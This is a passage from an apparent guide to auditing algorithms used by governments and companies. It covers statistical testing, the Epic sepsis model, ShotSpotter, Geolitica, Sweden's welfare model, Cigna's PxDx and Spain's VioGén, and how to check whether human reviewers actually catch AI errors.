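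A system with sound code can still fail if people don't use it as intended. An auditor who read only Rotterdam's code might have concluded that the city tested for bias, when staff never ran the test. Similarly, the customs profile's rules could have been sensible even though its settings were wrong. To catch such problems, an auditor needs to compare the code with logs and settings from the live system, then ask staff to explain any differences.

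### The case for limiting access

Dutch authorities have usually refused to open their welfare algorithms, citing privacy and intellectual property, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023). Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, also describes most municipalities as less forthcoming than Rotterdam.

The privacy argument is serious, but it is mainly a reason to protect people's records. Someone may still be recognisable from a record with 315 variables, some about mental health and relationships, after their name is removed. Rotterdam's accidental release shows how easily such records can get out. A city can often release the code, the model and the test results without the records.

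Amsterdam also allowed tests on the protected records. The journalists sent their code to city officials, who ran it on the real data and returned only totals, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

Intellectual property is a weaker reason to refuse access when a public body is buying the system, because the buyer can make access for auditors a condition of the contract. The Court of Audit recommended in 2022 that organisations document their agreements with suppliers and monitor whether suppliers keep to them. The identity office's trouble with its passport software suggests that agencies need this access as much as outsiders do.

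DWP's argument that people could use the details to avoid detection is stronger for variables people can change, such as the description of goods on a customs form, than for those they can't, such as a welfare applicant's age. For security reasons, the Court withheld details of how the customs profiles work, but it still reported that their effectiveness was unproven. Readers have to trust the Court's account of the evidence, but they at least have a conclusion from someone other than customs.

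Remote testing also requires the auditor to trust the officials who run the code. Lighthouse Reports acknowledged that Amsterdam could have sent back incorrect or invented figures, though it saw no sign of this. The city also could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and some new results differed from its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. An auditor can reduce these risks by watching officials run the code and by asking them to save the exact data and model version so someone else can repeat the test.

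## Testing a system from outside, through its outputs and results

When Amsterdam's officials ran the journalists' code on protected records, the journalists had to trust the figures officials gave them. Testing a system from outside avoids much of this dependence on the people who run it, and can show what the system does, though rarely why it does it.

### Three designs

One way to test a system is to submit two inputs that differ in a single respect and compare the answers. The journalists in the Rotterdam experiment did this, but they needed the model file. An outsider can do the same without the file if the system takes questions or forms from the public. For example, a tester could ask Helsinki's parking chatbot the same questions in Finnish, Swedish and English and compare the share of correct answers.

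A tester can submit two inputs that differ in only one detail and compare the answers. If the system always gives the same answer to the same input, different answers prove that the detail matters in that case. Chatbots built on language models often vary from one run to the next, so the tester also has to submit identical inputs several times to see how often the answers differ when nothing in the input has changed.

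Matched inputs don't work well when the output depends on a user's history, as it does on a video platform. Suppose a platform says it never recommends gambling videos to children. A tester would open accounts with different stated ages, have each one follow the same script of searches and viewing, and record the recommendations. The accounts should run at the same time, from the same place and on the same kind of device, or the tester may mistake an effect of location, for example, for an effect of age. Some accounts should also have the same stated age, because differences between their recommendations show how much variation to expect by chance. The test measures how the platform responds to the scripted behaviour, so it can't show how many real children see such videos.

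Comparing a system's past outputs with what then happened is usually a better way to test a performance claim. This requires records of both, with outcomes established independently of the system. The tests of hospital, police and welfare systems described below all use this design, and most of the disputes about them concern the outcome.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose an agency says that its system makes mistakes equally often for two groups, when the true error rates are 10 and 15 per cent. A tester who checked 100 cases from each group would detect the difference less than one time in five. The usual formula for the number needed in each group is:

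*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference where none exists to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. For error rates of 10 and 15 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 cases per group. Detecting a difference between 10 and 12.5 per cent takes about 2,500 cases per group.

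Matched inputs require fewer test cases because the test compares two versions of the same question. Suppose Helsinki's chatbot had error rates of 10 per cent in Finnish and 15 per cent in Swedish, and for one question in ten it got only one of the two versions right. About 310 questions, each asked in both languages, would be enough to detect the difference in error rates.

Tests that use automated accounts need more accounts than the total number of videos suggests. Twenty accounts that are each shown 100 videos provide far fewer than 2,000 independent cases, because the first videos played on an account influence the later ones. A standard correction divides the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of videos per account and *ρ* measures how alike one account's videos are. If *ρ* is only 0.1, the 2,000 videos count as about 180 independent ones.

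If a test of *n* cases finds no failures, a rule of thumb is that the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. At that rate, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The rule holds only if the test cases are a fair sample of real ones.

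### Why most alerts from an accurate detector can be false

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, sells a model that scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested its second version on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. At one of them, MetroHealth in Cleveland, patients developed sepsis in 1.8 per cent of visits. The researchers set the alert threshold low enough to catch 60 per cent of those cases. At that threshold, the model raised no alert in 96 per cent of visits without sepsis. At these rates, the model would catch about 108 of the 180 sepsis cases in every 10,000 visits and raise false alerts in about 393 other visits.

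| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 108 | 393 | 501 |
| No alert | 72 | 9,427 | 9,499 |
| Total | 180 | 9,820 | 10,000 |

The model is right about 9,535 of the 10,000 visits, so a salesperson could truthfully call it 95 per cent accurate. But nearly four out of five alerts are false, because there are so many more healthy patients than sick ones that even a low error rate among the healthy produces more false alerts than correct ones. (Before rounding, the researchers found that 20 per cent of alerts were correct.) A model that never raised an alert would be 98 per cent accurate. For anything rare, a checker should ask what share of the alerts were correct and what share of the real cases the system caught.

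Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version at three sites. AUROC measures how well a model ranks people. At 0.86, a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it 86 per cent of the time, while 0.5 is no better than chance. Wong and colleagues measured 0.82 to 0.92, which supports Epic's claim. But only 13 to 26 per cent of alerts were correct, depending on the hospital. That may be acceptable if a nurse briefly checks five patients to find one with sepsis, but not if all five are given a course of antibiotics.

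*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study of 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, found that the first version of Epic's model performed much worse than the company had reported. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with Epic's figure of 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised alerts for 18 per cent of hospitalised patients but still missed 67 per cent of those with sepsis. Only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged went on to have sepsis.

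Epic replied in a statement carried by TechTarget that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital does before using the model, and had picked a threshold that "casts a wide net". It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The objection about tuning was reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the 2026 study, in which every site first tuned the model's second version on its own historical data.

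Results at one hospital also don't reliably predict results at another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites tests in which the first version scored from 0.47 (worse than chance) to 0.83. In the 2026 study, the second version beat the first at all four health systems. Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

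### What counts as a correct alert

In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers behind the 2021 study, explained that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. He didn't think Epic had miscalculated. Epic relied on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The first version of Epic's model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well partly by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis, which doesn't help those doctors. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official one and left out scores that came after staff had acted.

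The second version avoids some of this. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic trains it on a clinical definition called Sepsis-3, which Wong and colleagues also used to grade it. But under their criteria, a patient counts as having sepsis only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert that prompted a doctor to do both could help create the case it had predicted. The researchers found that sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years after the hospitals switched models, so this effect was probably small.

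The result depends just as much on what counts as one alert. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. With one alert counted per visit, 13 to 26 per cent of alerts were correct. With every score above the threshold counted as an alert, and as correct only if sepsis followed within four hours, the figure was only 2 to 4 per cent.

New York City's police department (NYPD) uses a gunshot detector called ShotSpotter, but nobody knows whether most of its alerts were correct. Microphones pick up a bang, software classifies it, and staff at the company, SoundThinking, review the sound before alerting the police. The contract requires the system to detect 90 per cent of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covers. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in June 2024, compares the alerts in eight months of 2022 and 2023 with what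 officers found at the scene. Officers confirmed shootings for between 8 and 20 per cent of alerts, depending on the month. In June 2023 they responded to 940 alerts, confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 unfounded and left the other 771 unconfirmed.

SoundThinking nevertheless usually met its 90 per cent target outside Manhattan, because the contract measures something else:

*performance = alerts sent / (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)*

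Under this formula, a false alert raises the score. In February 2022 the company sent 105 alerts in Manhattan, its sensors missed 25 shootings, and it wrongly dismissed another five, so it scored 78 per cent. If it had also sent 165 alerts about fireworks, it would have scored 270 / 300, the required 90 per cent. The contract score and the share of confirmed shootings can also move in opposite directions. The auditors included July 2022 because it had the worst contract score of the financial year, but it had the highest share of confirmed shootings in their sample.

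The police objected that a shooting can leave no evidence. Bratton, Morial and Clark made the same argument for the company in *SoundThinking Dispatches NYC Comptroller Report’s Misleading Assertions on ShotSpotter* (2024), saying that people who fire guns leave quickly and sometimes pick up the casings. This is a good objection. The June figures show only that between 5 and 87 per cent of alerts were false. The lower figure counts the alerts that officers judged unfounded, and the higher one adds those they couldn't confirm. The comptroller at the time, Brad Lander, ignored that range when he said in New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) that the system sent officers to "car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87 percent of the time", a claim his own audit doesn't support.

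The company's figures have the opposite weakness, because they count an alert as correct unless somebody reports otherwise. SoundThinking cites an accuracy rate above 97 per cent from Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022*. Edgeworth acknowledges that this rate depends on clients reporting errors to the company, and describes tests of whether differences in reporting had distorted it. In *Has ShotSpotter or any of its customers ever tested the system*, SoundThinking puts false positives at 0.5 per cent across all customers, but New York's officers judged ten times that share of alerts unfounded in June 2023. Missed shootings are also hard to count, since the police learn of them mainly from 911 calls and patrols, and the company says that more than 80 per cent of gunfire goes unreported to 911.

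The audit also contains evidence in ShotSpotter's favour. Nobody had called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings. Officers arrived 1 minute 38 seconds faster after an alert than after a 911 call about outdoor gunfire, although public data had suggested a gain of about five minutes. The police pointed out that this comparison leaves out the time a person takes to decide to call.

To narrow the range of 5 to 87 per cent, the police could draw a random sample of unconfirmed alerts and investigate each one thoroughly, using camera footage and door-to-door questions. The auditors recommended a fuller evaluation before any renewal, but the NYPD said there wasn't time. According to SoundThinking (2025), the NYPD renewed the contract in February 2025 for three years at about $21.8 million. SoundThinking also reported average monthly accuracy of 94 per cent for 2024.

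### Comparing a system with a simple alternative

A very low score can be misleading too. Geolitica, formerly PredPol, sold American police departments software that predicted where and when crimes were most likely. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that fewer than 100 of 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, matched a reported crime, a success rate below 0.5 per cent. The rate was 0.6 per cent for robberies and aggravated assaults, and 0.1 per cent for burglaries.

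The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared Geolitica's predictions, which journalists had found on an unsecured server, with crime reports they obtained from the police. They counted a prediction as correct if somebody reported a crime of the right type inside the predicted box during the right police shift. To be generous to the company, they made the boxes 600 feet across instead of the 500 that Geolitica claimed.

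Geolitica also said that patrols in the boxes deterred crime. If so, a good prediction would look false whenever an officer turned up. The journalists therefore left out the 129 predictions that coincided with a patrol. They could do this only in Plainfield, because none of the other 37 departments they had investigated supplied enough patrol data. Of the patrolled predictions, 44 were for robbery or assault, and no matching crime followed any of them. The Markup was right to draw no conclusion about deterrence from this, because zero out of 44 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 7 per cent, more than ten times the rate where nobody patrolled.

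A different problem with the headline figure is that predictions far outnumbered crimes. Geolitica made 80 predictions a day, while Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the relevant types in 297 days. If each crime could match only one prediction, even perfect software would have scored about 1.4 per cent. Some predictions overlapped, so the real maximum was slightly higher. The share of crimes that the software anticipated is more informative. It was 34 of 336, or 10 per cent, despite the large number of predictions.

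Whether 10 per cent is poor depends on what a simpler method would have achieved. The Markup judged the software "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map", but gave no figure for random guessing. A fairer comparison would use the same number of boxes, placed wherever Plainfield had recorded the most crime the year before. Such a map might do quite well, because crime clusters heavily. The Markup cites a study of Seattle in which half of reported incidents occurred on 4.5 per cent of blocks. If the map did as well as the software, the department would have paid $20,500 in the first year for predictions it could have made itself.

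Another limitation is that victims report fewer than half of violent crimes to the police, so some correct predictions may have been counted as wrong. But even if half of the correct predictions were missed this way, the success rate would still have been under 1 per cent.

Geolitica didn't respond to the findings and was already planning to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking hired its engineers but said it had not bought the prediction code. Plainfield's police captain, David Guarino, doubted the department had used the software much, "if at all". But Geolitica's website quoted a former Plainfield sergeant who described a robbery ten feet from a predicted location. With 80 boxes a day, a few such hits were almost inevitable, so a vendor's success stories are weak evidence.

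### When only flagged people have outcomes

A hospital eventually learns which of its patients had sepsis, whether or not the model flagged them, but a benefits agency usually investigates only the people its model selects. The agency can count how many flags were correct, but it doesn't know how many claimants' mistakes the model missed, or whether the groups the model selects most often really make more mistakes. Investigating a random sample of the people the model didn't select lets the agency estimate both.

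Sweden's Social Insurance Agency had such a sample but refused to share it. The agency used machine learning to choose which parents to investigate among those who had claimed compensation for staying at home with a sick child. Its supervisory body concluded in 2018 that the model did not ensure equal treatment, and the agency rejected that conclusion. The agency refused to give journalists the code, the list of inputs or the outcome data. It once refused a request on grounds of confidentiality, although it had already published the information in its annual reports. Lighthouse Reports then asked the supervisory body for the data behind its report and received it.

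The data covered 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random. The journalists could not see how the model worked, but they could compare groups. Each figure below is the rate for the first group divided by the rate for the second.

| Groups compared | Selected by the model | Wrongly flagged, among people with no mistakes | Share of flags that were correct |
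|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| Without and with a degree | over 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below and above median income | nearly 3 | over 3 | 1.09 |

For three of the four comparisons, the measures conflict as they did in Amsterdam. The model wrongly flagged more people with a foreign background, yet its flags on them were more often correct. The newsroom ProPublica and the company behind COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, had a public dispute in 2016 over a similar conflict, because each chose a different measure. The Swedish result for women is harder to dispute, because none of the measures conflict.

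In the random sample, women did not make more mistakes than men. But the sample contained only about 460 men and 590 women, and reliably distinguishing a mistake rate of 10 per cent from one of 15 per cent takes 680 people per group. A modest difference therefore can't be ruled out. Lighthouse Reports also compared each group's share of the mistakes in the random sample with its share of the people the model selected, and still found that the model selected too many women.

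Lighthouse Reports obtained the agency's own fairness test and applied it to the data. A group fails the first step only if its share of the people selected is at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or if the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points. The journalists calculated that the model could select nearly four times as many women as men and still pass. Only people with higher education failed the first step, because their share had halved, and they passed the second. The agency could therefore have truthfully said that its model had passed a fairness test.

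The agency didn't challenge the journalists' analysis. It replied that being wrongly selected is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. It also said that its models were more accurate than random selection. Anyone can now check that claim for 2017, because Lighthouse Reports published the data.

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025. The welfare agency stopped using the model that summer and said in Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* that it did so to assess whether the model complied with the EU's new AI law. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case in November without deciding whether the model had been lawful. The journalists' results describe the model as it was in 2017. The welfare agency refused to release later data, so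 outsiders cannot tell whether the model had improved by the time the agency stopped using it.

### Systems that outsiders can't easily test

Outsiders could not have tested the Swedish model with matched inputs, because that would have meant submitting false benefit claims. Nor can they test most systems that governments use to detect fraud or crime this way, because members of the public never see the score and can't try again with one detail changed. Testers need outcome data instead, and the Swedish case suggests asking every body that might hold a copy, including regulators, auditors and courts.

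Online platforms are easy to reach, but their terms of service often forbid fake accounts and automated collection. A tester who breaks these terms may lose the accounts halfway through a study or face a legal threat, so legal advice is worth getting first. Testers can instead ask real users to donate records of what they saw, although volunteers are rarely typical. The EU's Digital Services Act also lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms, but the researchers then depend on the platform to supply complete data.

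A company that detects a test can also treat the test accounts differently from real ones, and it can update the system while the test is running. Testers can check for an update by repeating some of the first inputs at the end, and statistical tests can help establish whether the model has changed. If the answers have shifted by more than the usual variation, the results may describe two different systems. Testers should also record the date and exact wording of every input, so that the company can't dismiss the result as impossible to reproduce.

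## Checking whether people really review what the AI produces

Sweden's welfare agency and DWP have answered concerns about their models by saying that a human always makes the final decision. External tests can't confirm this, so a checker has to look at the conditions reviewers work in and what they do when the system is wrong.

### What a reviewer needs

An assurance that a person reviews the AI's output can be literally true even if that person clicks "approve" without reading anything. The review protects people only if all of these conditions hold.

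| Condition | Evidence to look for | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer sees the case before the output takes effect | Times of the output, the first opening of the file and the action | Payments stop before anyone opens the file |
| The reviewer has enough time | Review times for individual cases | Many reviews that last only a few seconds |
| The reviewer has information besides the output | The screens and files that reviewers use | A score with no case file |
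| The reviewer has authority to disagree | Instructions to staff | A manager must approve rejections but not acceptances |
| The reviewer knows what mistakes the system tends to make | Training materials | A general course that doesn't mention the system |
| The reviewer sometimes disagrees, for good reason | Overrides, with later checks on who was right | No overrides, or overrides that are mostly wrong |

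Training is often the hardest of these to confirm from public records. Das and colleagues found that few entries in the US inventories reported established training, and even those didn't describe what operators learn about overriding the AI.

Some of the conditions conflict. DWP hides from its caseworkers what part the model played in a referral, so they can't defer to the model, but they also can't learn to recognise its mistakes.

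### How long reviewers spend

Time is usually the easiest condition to check, since many case systems log it. Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, has a system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") that flags claims when the pairing of procedure and diagnosis isn't on the company's list of acceptable combinations. Company doctors then sign the refusals.

ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reviewed internal records and found that Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months. A former Cigna doctor said that they "literally click and submit," and that a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

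With an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, the doctors could not have read most of the files, though they could have reviewed a few carefully. A doctor who spent two minutes on one claim in every hundred, and no time on the other 99, would have the same average.

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and declined to give details. Cigna Healthcare (2023) later described PxDx as simple software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", used on claims for about 50 low-cost procedures after patients have had them. It said it automatically pays the vast majority of the claims it checks this way, and that PxDx refusals make up less than 1 per cent of all its claims. These are fair points about how much harm the system can do, but they don't address whether doctors review the refusals. If matching codes requires no medical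 judgement, Cigna could have said that software makes the decision.

Short review times don't show how many refusals were wrong, and the number of successful appeals is a poor guide too, because it leaves out everyone who gave up and paid. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal before an outside reviewer overturned it, seven months after the test.

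Patients have sued Cigna, alleging that their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors do decide, because they use the system. The judge rejected a reading of the plan that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, 2025).

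The judge had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish how Cigna's doctors work. The judge also removed three of the six patients from this part of the case, because Cigna gave evidence that PxDx had never processed their claims and the patients didn't rebut it. Anyone who starts from individual complaints should confirm early that the system handled those cases.

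Outsiders can't use an FOI request to get a private insurer's records, but a lawsuit can force the company to hand them to the other side. In August 2026, lawyers for both sides reported in *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages and several of its witnesses had testified. Some of this evidence may become public if the case reaches trial, which the court had scheduled for November 2027.

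### How hard it is to disagree

Even reviewers with plenty of time may accept a system's output if disagreeing with it is difficult. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on rights and the internet. Staff interviewed each person and entered the answers. The software scored each entry from 0 to 8, and the total determined the person's profile and what help they could apply for. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, reports that the rules made it difficult to change a person's profile.

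A member of staff was therefore present throughout the interview but had little influence over the result. Staff who thought a profile was wrong might have found it easier to go back and change an answer than to override the profile, and the records would then show no override. A checker should ask staff how they work around a system as well as how they formally override it.

Britain's Home Office, which runs the immigration system, makes rejecting a recommendation harder than accepting it. Its tool IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) uses rules, not machine learning, to recommend people for steps such as preparing their removal from the country. According to redacted staff manuals that the campaign group Privacy International (2025) obtained after a long freedom of information dispute, officials can accept a recommendation without giving a reason, but to reject one they must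 choose a reason from a list. When rejecting a recommendation in a removal case, they must also update other databases so that IPIC doesn't recommend the person again. They then have 5 days to change an acceptance and 20 days to change a rejection.

Another part of IPIC selects people whose details the Home Office may share with other public bodies. Its manual tells managers to inform the team responsible for the rules if "too many cases have been rejected".

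In *Automating the hostile environment*, Privacy International asks what would stop officials with targets and backlogs from approving recommendations because it is less work. The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC only makes recommendations, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones, and that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Accepting a recommendation has no effect until staff enter the action in the main casework system. According to the manuals, officials' reasons for rejecting recommendations are recorded to find faults in the rules or the data, which is a sensible purpose. The ICO accepted that IPIC only makes recommendations but, according to Privacy International, didn't comment on what the human review involves.

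The manuals show that rejecting a recommendation takes more effort than accepting it, but they don't show that officials approve bad ones. The Home Office probably has figures that would help, because managers can produce reports on activity in IPIC for periods of up to six months. A checker could request the number of recommendations that officials accepted, rejected and put on hold under each set of rules. The Home Office could also reduce the imbalance without adding much work by requiring officials to give a reason for a random sample of acceptances.

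### What an override rate can show

Suppose that a share *e* of a system's outputs are wrong, that reviewers override a share *o* of all outputs, and that a share *q* of those overrides are right. Then:

*share of errors caught = q × o / e*

If 8 per cent of 10,000 outputs are wrong and reviewers override 2 per cent, there are 800 errors and only 200 overrides. Even if every override corrects an error, reviewers catch only a quarter of the errors. Outsiders may be able to do this calculation without seeing any case files, by getting the error rate from an evaluation and the override rate from an FOI request.

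A mistaken override makes a correct output wrong. For a yes-or-no output, the error rate after review is *e − o(2q − 1)*, so review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. The table applies both formulas to four invented offices.

| Office | Errors before review | Override rate | Overrides that are right | Errors caught | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 2% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
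| B | 8% | 2% | 100% | 25% | 6% |
| C | 8% | 2% | 50% | 12.5% | 8% |
| D | 8% | 20% | 10% | 25% | 24% |

Offices A, B and C all have an override rate of 2 per cent, but Office A's reviewers catch every error and Office C's make no overall improvement. A low override rate therefore doesn't show whether review works until somebody has measured the error rate. A high rate isn't necessarily reassuring either, since Office D's staff override one output in five but triple the number of errors.

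The override rate also depends on what an organisation counts. Including outputs that no person sees, such as automatic approvals, makes the rate look lower than it is for the cases people review, while counting corrected spelling mistakes as overrides makes it look higher. An average can also hide a type of case in which reviewers never disagree with the AI.

Reviewers may also see only the options that the system offers. The Home Office says that in August 2023 it stopped using a separate tool for reviewing the GPS tracking of people on immigration bail. Privacy International found that the tool could recommend keeping someone's ankle tag or moving them to a handheld tracker, but not ending the tracking. If a caseworker approved the handheld tracker for somebody who no longer needed tracking, the records would show that the caseworker agreed with the tool, and nobody would count an error.

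### Spain's 95 per cent

Spanish police use software called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. Officers enter her answers to a set of questions, and VioGén calculates the risk that he will attack her again. The risk level helps determine what protection she gets. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* explains that officers can raise the level if they think the danger is greater.

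Officials said that officers accept VioGén's score about 95 per cent of the time, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times report carried by The Star. That would mean officers override about 5 per cent of scores. If VioGén misjudges 5 per cent of cases in ways an officer could notice, officers might be correcting all of those errors, but if it misjudges 20 per cent, they are correcting at most a quarter.

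The figure may also be very old. AlgorithmWatch and Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) both take it from a study published in 2014. The officials may have had newer data, but Spain has since overhauled the system, according to Spain in English's *Spain overhauls ‘VioGén’ programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (2025). Eticas, which audits algorithms, also reports the figure as 95 per cent of officers choosing not to alter the score, rather than officers leaving 95 per cent of scores unaltered. If officers change one score in twenty, all of them may occasionally disagree with the system, or a few may disagree often and the rest never.

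An error, for the purpose of the formula, has to be something that a careful reviewer could have noticed at the time. About 8 per cent of the women VioGén rated at negligible risk, and 14 per cent of those at low risk, reported being harmed again, but these figures aren't error rates that can go into the formula. If a woman's risk really was 8 per cent, the score was right even if she was harmed again, and no officer could have known that she would be.

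The New York Times also found that 55 of 98 women in a judicial review of killings (56 per cent) had scores of negligible or low risk, so VioGén missed more than half of those who died. By comparison, The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that VioGén put about 85 per cent of all active cases at little risk in November 2024. If the score had nothing to do with danger, about 85 per cent of the women killed should have had low scores too. The lower figure suggests that VioGén does identify some of the women in most danger, though the comparison is rough because the killings and the active cases come from different years.

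Juan José López-Ossorio, a psychologist who has long been in charge of VioGén, told ABC News that officers with a lot of experience with the tool tend to trust it, and that it reduces the biases in their judgement. He wants the tool and the professional to work together. The officers' trust may well explain why they agree with the tool so often, since they should usually agree with a good tool. But experience justifies trust only if officers learn what happened to the women whose scores they accepted. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers become less willing to question the score as their workload increases, though workload has nothing to do with whether the score is right.

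There is little independent evidence to settle this. Eticas offered the interior ministry a free, confidential internal audit, which the ministry never accepted. In BBC News' *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, the criminologist Juan José Medina said that nobody has done the studies needed to show how VioGén influences the police or the courts.

### Testing reviewers on known errors

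To measure what share of errors reviewers catch, a checker needs an independent set of right answers. One way to get them is to have experienced staff review a random sample of finished cases again, using the full files but without seeing the system's output or the first reviewer's decision. Two of them should judge each case separately, because a case on which experts disagree isn't a clear error. The checker then counts how many of the system's clear errors the first reviewer corrected.

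Measuring the share of AI errors that reviewers catch takes a lot of work when errors are rare. With an error rate of 8 per cent, a sample of 1,000 cases would contain about 80 errors. If the first reviewers had corrected 20 of them, the true share caught would probably be between 15 and 35 per cent. That range is wide, but it would still be enough to refute a claim that staff catch most mistakes.

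The Home Office already does something similar with the part of IPIC used for sharing people's details. Managers check a sample of the recommendations that caseworkers have accepted or rejected, and inspectors heard that staff were checking 100 cases a month. But a manager who can see both the recommendation and the caseworker's decision may defer to them. Removing that information from some of the files would take little effort and make this a much better test.

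Spain could use the same method on the 55 killings. Researchers would mix those files with files on women who had the same scores but were not harmed again, remove everything that revealed the outcome, and ask experienced officers to rate the danger. If the officers raised the risk level much more often for the women who died, the original officers probably missed warning signs. If they didn't, the signs probably weren't in the files, and improving the questions would help more than finding better reviewers.

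The more efficient method is to insert known errors into the reviewers' normal work. A tester takes old cases with well-established answers, attaches a wrong recommendation to each and puts them in the queue. Inserting 100 errors gives reviewers as many chances to catch a mistake as 1,250 ordinary cases with an 8 per cent error rate. If reviewers catch none of the first 30, their true catch rate is very unlikely to be above 10 per cent.

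The details of the test decide whether its result means anything:

- The errors should resemble the system's real ones, including wrongly clearing people as well as wrongly flagging them. Reviewers may catch an impossible date of birth and still miss a plausible but mistaken fraud flag.
- Staff can know that tests take place, but not which cases are tests. Inserted errors should also be uncommon, or reviewers will become more suspicious than usual.
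- Some test cases need correct recommendations. Otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.
- Somebody must intercept the test decisions before they affect a real person.

Adding a version with no recommendation shows how much the system influences people. Suppose reviewers get 80 per cent of a set of cases right on their own, but only 50 per cent when the system gives them the wrong answer. The bad advice has then lowered their accuracy by 30 percentage points. About 36 cases of each kind would usually be enough to detect such a large effect, by the sample-size formula used earlier for outside tests. The cases should be spread across many reviewers, since 36 decisions by one person show only how that person works. If reviewers did equally badly without the advice, the problem would be their training or the files, and telling them to trust the system less wouldn't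 help.

Outsiders can't put cases with known errors into a government office's review queue, but they can ask whether the office has done so. A useful freedom of information (FOI) request would ask for the number of errors inserted in the latest test, the number staff caught and the version of the system in use. If the office says it has no such record, its reviewers may still be good, but it can't know how many errors they catch.

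### Whether requiring a human makes things better

Ben Green, a researcher who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. If officials assume that a reviewer will catch the errors, they have less reason to fix the system or stop using it. The reviewer may also get the blame for mistakes that nobody in that job could have prevented.

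DWP's analysts and Sweden's welfare agency both treated human review more or less as a reason not to worry about unfairness in their models. In Spain, according to Eticas, a legal provision on auditing automated government decisions covers only fully automated ones. VioGén falls outside that provision because an officer confirms the score, even if the officer almost never changes it.

Others think the answer is to design oversight better. López-Ossorio, for example, argues for combining the tool with professional judgement. Privacy International is much more critical of the systems it studies, but it too calls for meaningful human review of IPIC's recommendations. Removing the reviewers would also leave more people with wrong decisions, because even Office B's reviewers catch a quarter of the errors.

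The disagreement is partly about how officials behave. Green's argument is strongest where an agency would have fixed or withdrawn a bad system if it couldn't point to a reviewer. It is weaker where the agency would have used the system anyway, since some review is then better than none. Outsiders can rarely know which is true, but they can insist that an agency take credit only for the errors its reviewers have been shown to catch. If Office B's system is wrong 8 per cent of the time and its reviewers catch a quarter of the errors, the office has to defend an error rate of 6 per cent.

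## Checking whether a product sold as AI is AI

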